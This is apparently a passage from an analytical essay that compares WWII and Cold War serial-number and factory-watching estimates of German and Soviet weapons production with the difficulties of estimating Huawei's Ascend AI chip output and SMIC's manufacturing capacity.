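Another estimate based on parts was far too high. Analysts could not work out how the Germans numbered finished V-1 flying bombs, so they used the serial numbers on components such as fuel controls. They estimated that German factories had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true number was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal was holding up assembly while component makers kept making parts. The analysts could see that Germany was launching far fewer bombs than their estimate implied, but they learned why only after the war.

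The serial numbers on V-1 components gave a sensible estimate of component production, but the estimate of bombs was wrong because it assumed that every set of components became a bomb. An analyst who estimates Ascend output from processor dies could make the same mistake, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory may limit the number of finished chips, as a shortage of sheet metal limited the number of V-1s.

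Serial numbers can also lead analysts to underestimate a rival's output. The Germans numbered their experimental V-2 rockets in a separate series and fired none of them at England or Belgium, so the first V-2 estimate was 670 when the true total was 1,900. Later estimates, which covered only new production, were off by at most 17 per cent. Estimates for assault guns were 71 per cent too low in 1942 and 62 per cent too low in 1943, mainly because collectors in the field had neglected these vehicles. The analysts had a separate estimate of the guns mounted on them, which pointed to the right level, but did not adopt it.

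In Ruggles and Brodie's comparison of serial-number estimates by type and year, which leaves out the V-1, every large error was an underestimate. Missing a series of serial numbers makes the total too low, whereas misjudging how a rival uses its factories usually makes an estimate from capacity too high. The two methods are useful together because they tend to err in opposite directions.

### What each check measures

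| Check | What it measures | How it can mislead | Use for Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting finished goods at bases or in stores | stock in the places seen | other places may hold more | very limited, because the chips are indoors |
| Watching a plant's exits | deliveries | poor visibility; repaired units that look new | very limited, because packaging hides the product |
| Serial numbers | total number made | gaps, separate series, biased samples | possible if the numbers follow a pattern |
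| Teardowns | design and origin of parts | one unit may not be typical | available for the 910C |
| Customs records and equipment sales | imported parts and machines | smuggling, stockpiles, machines with several uses | partial |
| Company accounts | sales, spending and utilisation | totals that combine many products | available for SMIC, but not by process |
| Goods seen in service | units in use | unseen sites; stock not yet installed | partial, through customers and data centres |

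Observers who watch a plant's exits often enough can measure its output almost directly. In the CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956), analysts estimated, based partly on the experience of the American aircraft industry, that Plant 23 in Moscow had built 29 Bisons in the first half of that year. A footnote added that evidence received too late for the tables suggested fewer than 10. The analysts had already cut their count for earlier years, and the small number of Bisons seen at the plant supported the cut.

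Analysts can also use exits to detect a change of product, though they can't always tell what the plant will make next. The same analysts noticed that no Beagle light bombers had left Plant 30 in Moscow since February 1956. They concluded that production had probably stopped and that the plant might be preparing to make a new jet bomber. By the CIA's later count, Plant 30 built 320 piston-engined transports that year and had no new bomber in series production.

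From late April 1960, observers at Plant 23 saw a large helicopter, the Hook, almost every time they looked, and the CIA suspected that the plant was switching to it. The CIA's *Photographic Intelligence Report Moskva Airframe Plant Fili 23 Moskva, USSR* records 12 Hooks and no Bisons at a later inspection of the factory's airfield. Nobody can watch SMIC this way, because a lorry full of AI processors looks the same as one full of phone processors.

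Chips in service are hard to see for a similar reason. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system holds 384 Ascend chips in 16 racks. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were put into such systems, they would fill some 27,000 racks, all indoors. An outsider may be able to estimate a data centre's electricity supply, but the computing power this supports depends on the chips inside. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the one before, so analysts who know the power supply but not the generation of chip could be wrong by a factor of five. Estimates of Soviet uranium had the same weakness once centrifuges replaced diffusion.

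### What markings on an Ascend could reveal

It is unclear whether anyone has sampled serial numbers or date codes on Ascend chips. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis relied mainly on other evidence. Published reports do not explain how the Commerce Department and the research firm IDC reached their figures for 2025, so either could have used these markings.

If Huawei numbered finished chips in order, the serial numbers of 50 randomly chosen chips would in theory give the total to within about 2 per cent, whether Huawei had made 100,000 or a million. In practice the sample would not be random. A cloud company that buys 1,000 chips from one batch will have 1,000 similar numbers, which give little more information about the total than one would. Huawei may also number each model separately or leave gaps, as German tank makers did. A company can defeat the method altogether by drawing serial numbers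 at random from a very long list.

Analysts can combine a few serial numbers with an estimate of capacity. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) starts with a range of possible totals and uses the captured serial numbers to calculate the probability of each. For chips, factory capacity could set the upper limit of that range.

Suppose an analyst finds one Ascend chip numbered 400,000, believes Huawei cannot have made more than 1.6 million, and beforehand considers every total up to that limit equally likely. The total is then as likely to be above 800,000 as below it. If the limit were 6.4 million, that midpoint would be 1.6 million, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed capacity. But if the analyst finds ten chips and the highest number is still 400,000, the midpoint is about 430,000 with either limit. Simon warns that such calculations leave out the uncertainty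 from a biased sample.

Dates could be even more useful than serial numbers because they help separate new production from old stock. During the war, analysts wanted to know whether Germany was running short of ammunition. Every round carried its date of assembly, so the analysts measured how long captured rounds had waited before reaching the front. For most types, the delay was long enough to suggest ample stocks, and local shortages turned out to come from transport problems.

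Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia's Kh-101 Production Capacity* (2022) applies similar reasoning to Russian cruise missiles. The missiles' serial numbers appear to include a batch number and a position within the batch. Russia also seemed to be firing some of the missiles soon after making them, which could mean its stocks were low.

The dates on parts inside Ascend chips could show how quickly Huawei is using up its foreign stock. If chips finished in 2026 still contain South Korean memory from 2024, the stockpile has lasted. If the memory was made well after the American controls took effect in December 2024, someone has probably smuggled it. A single teardown can establish that Huawei uses foreign memory, but estimating the share of its chips that contain it would require a broad sample.

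### What is easier to estimate than in the Soviet case

Analysts who obtain a Chinese Ascend chip can cut it open, measure the dies and identify who made the memory. In the 1950s, American analysts had to judge the Soviet Bison bomber mostly from a distance.

SMIC also publishes accounts, which no Soviet aircraft plant did. SMIC and Huawei sell to many companies, so more people may notice and mention late deliveries, rising prices or changes of plan. Plant 23 delivered its bombers to one government, which kept its purchases secret.

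Sales of imported lithography scanners also make SMIC's maximum output easier to estimate than Plant 23's was from floor space, despite uncertainty about second-hand machines and how SMIC uses each scanner.

Analysts can also check an estimate of SMIC's output against Huawei's phone sales, a check with no Soviet equivalent. Market researchers count those sales, and the advanced phones need processors from the same SMIC lines as the Ascends. If the estimated wafers could not supply the phones Huawei has sold, the estimate must be too low, unless Huawei had other processors in stock. Phone sales therefore give analysts a minimum for SMIC's output to compare with the maximum from the scanners.

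### What is harder

Bombers are difficult to hide from overhead cameras, and photographs from U-2s and satellites exposed the worst overestimates of existing Soviet bombers and missiles. Overhead photographs cannot show how many Ascend chips are inside a building.

SMIC's many customers also make it harder to estimate how much of its work goes to any one product. Plant 23 built almost nothing but Bisons in the late 1950s, so an observer who counted the large aircraft leaving it had most of the information needed to estimate Bison production. SMIC can switch its advanced lines between phone processors and AI chips without any visible change to the factory.

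Chips also depend on more separate supplies than bombers did. A Bison was finished when it flew out of the factory, while an Ascend chip may contain dies and memory from different countries, in a mix that can change within a year. The United States controls some of these supplies, so a new export rule or successful smuggling can quickly make an estimate out of date.

The American agencies could list Bisons, Bears and Badgers separately because there were only a few types, each with a fairly clear role. Analysts who compare Huawei with Nvidia have to add up many kinds of chip, and the result depends on which feature they use to weight the chips.

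By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 can do 6.75 times as many calculations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT when both use 4-bit numbers, but it moves data to and from memory only twice as fast. The 240,000 950DTs that Huawei might make with Chinese memory in 2026 would equal about 36,000 B300s for work limited by calculation speed and 120,000 for work limited by memory speed. Epoch AI expects the gap between the chips to be wider in practice, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its hardware.
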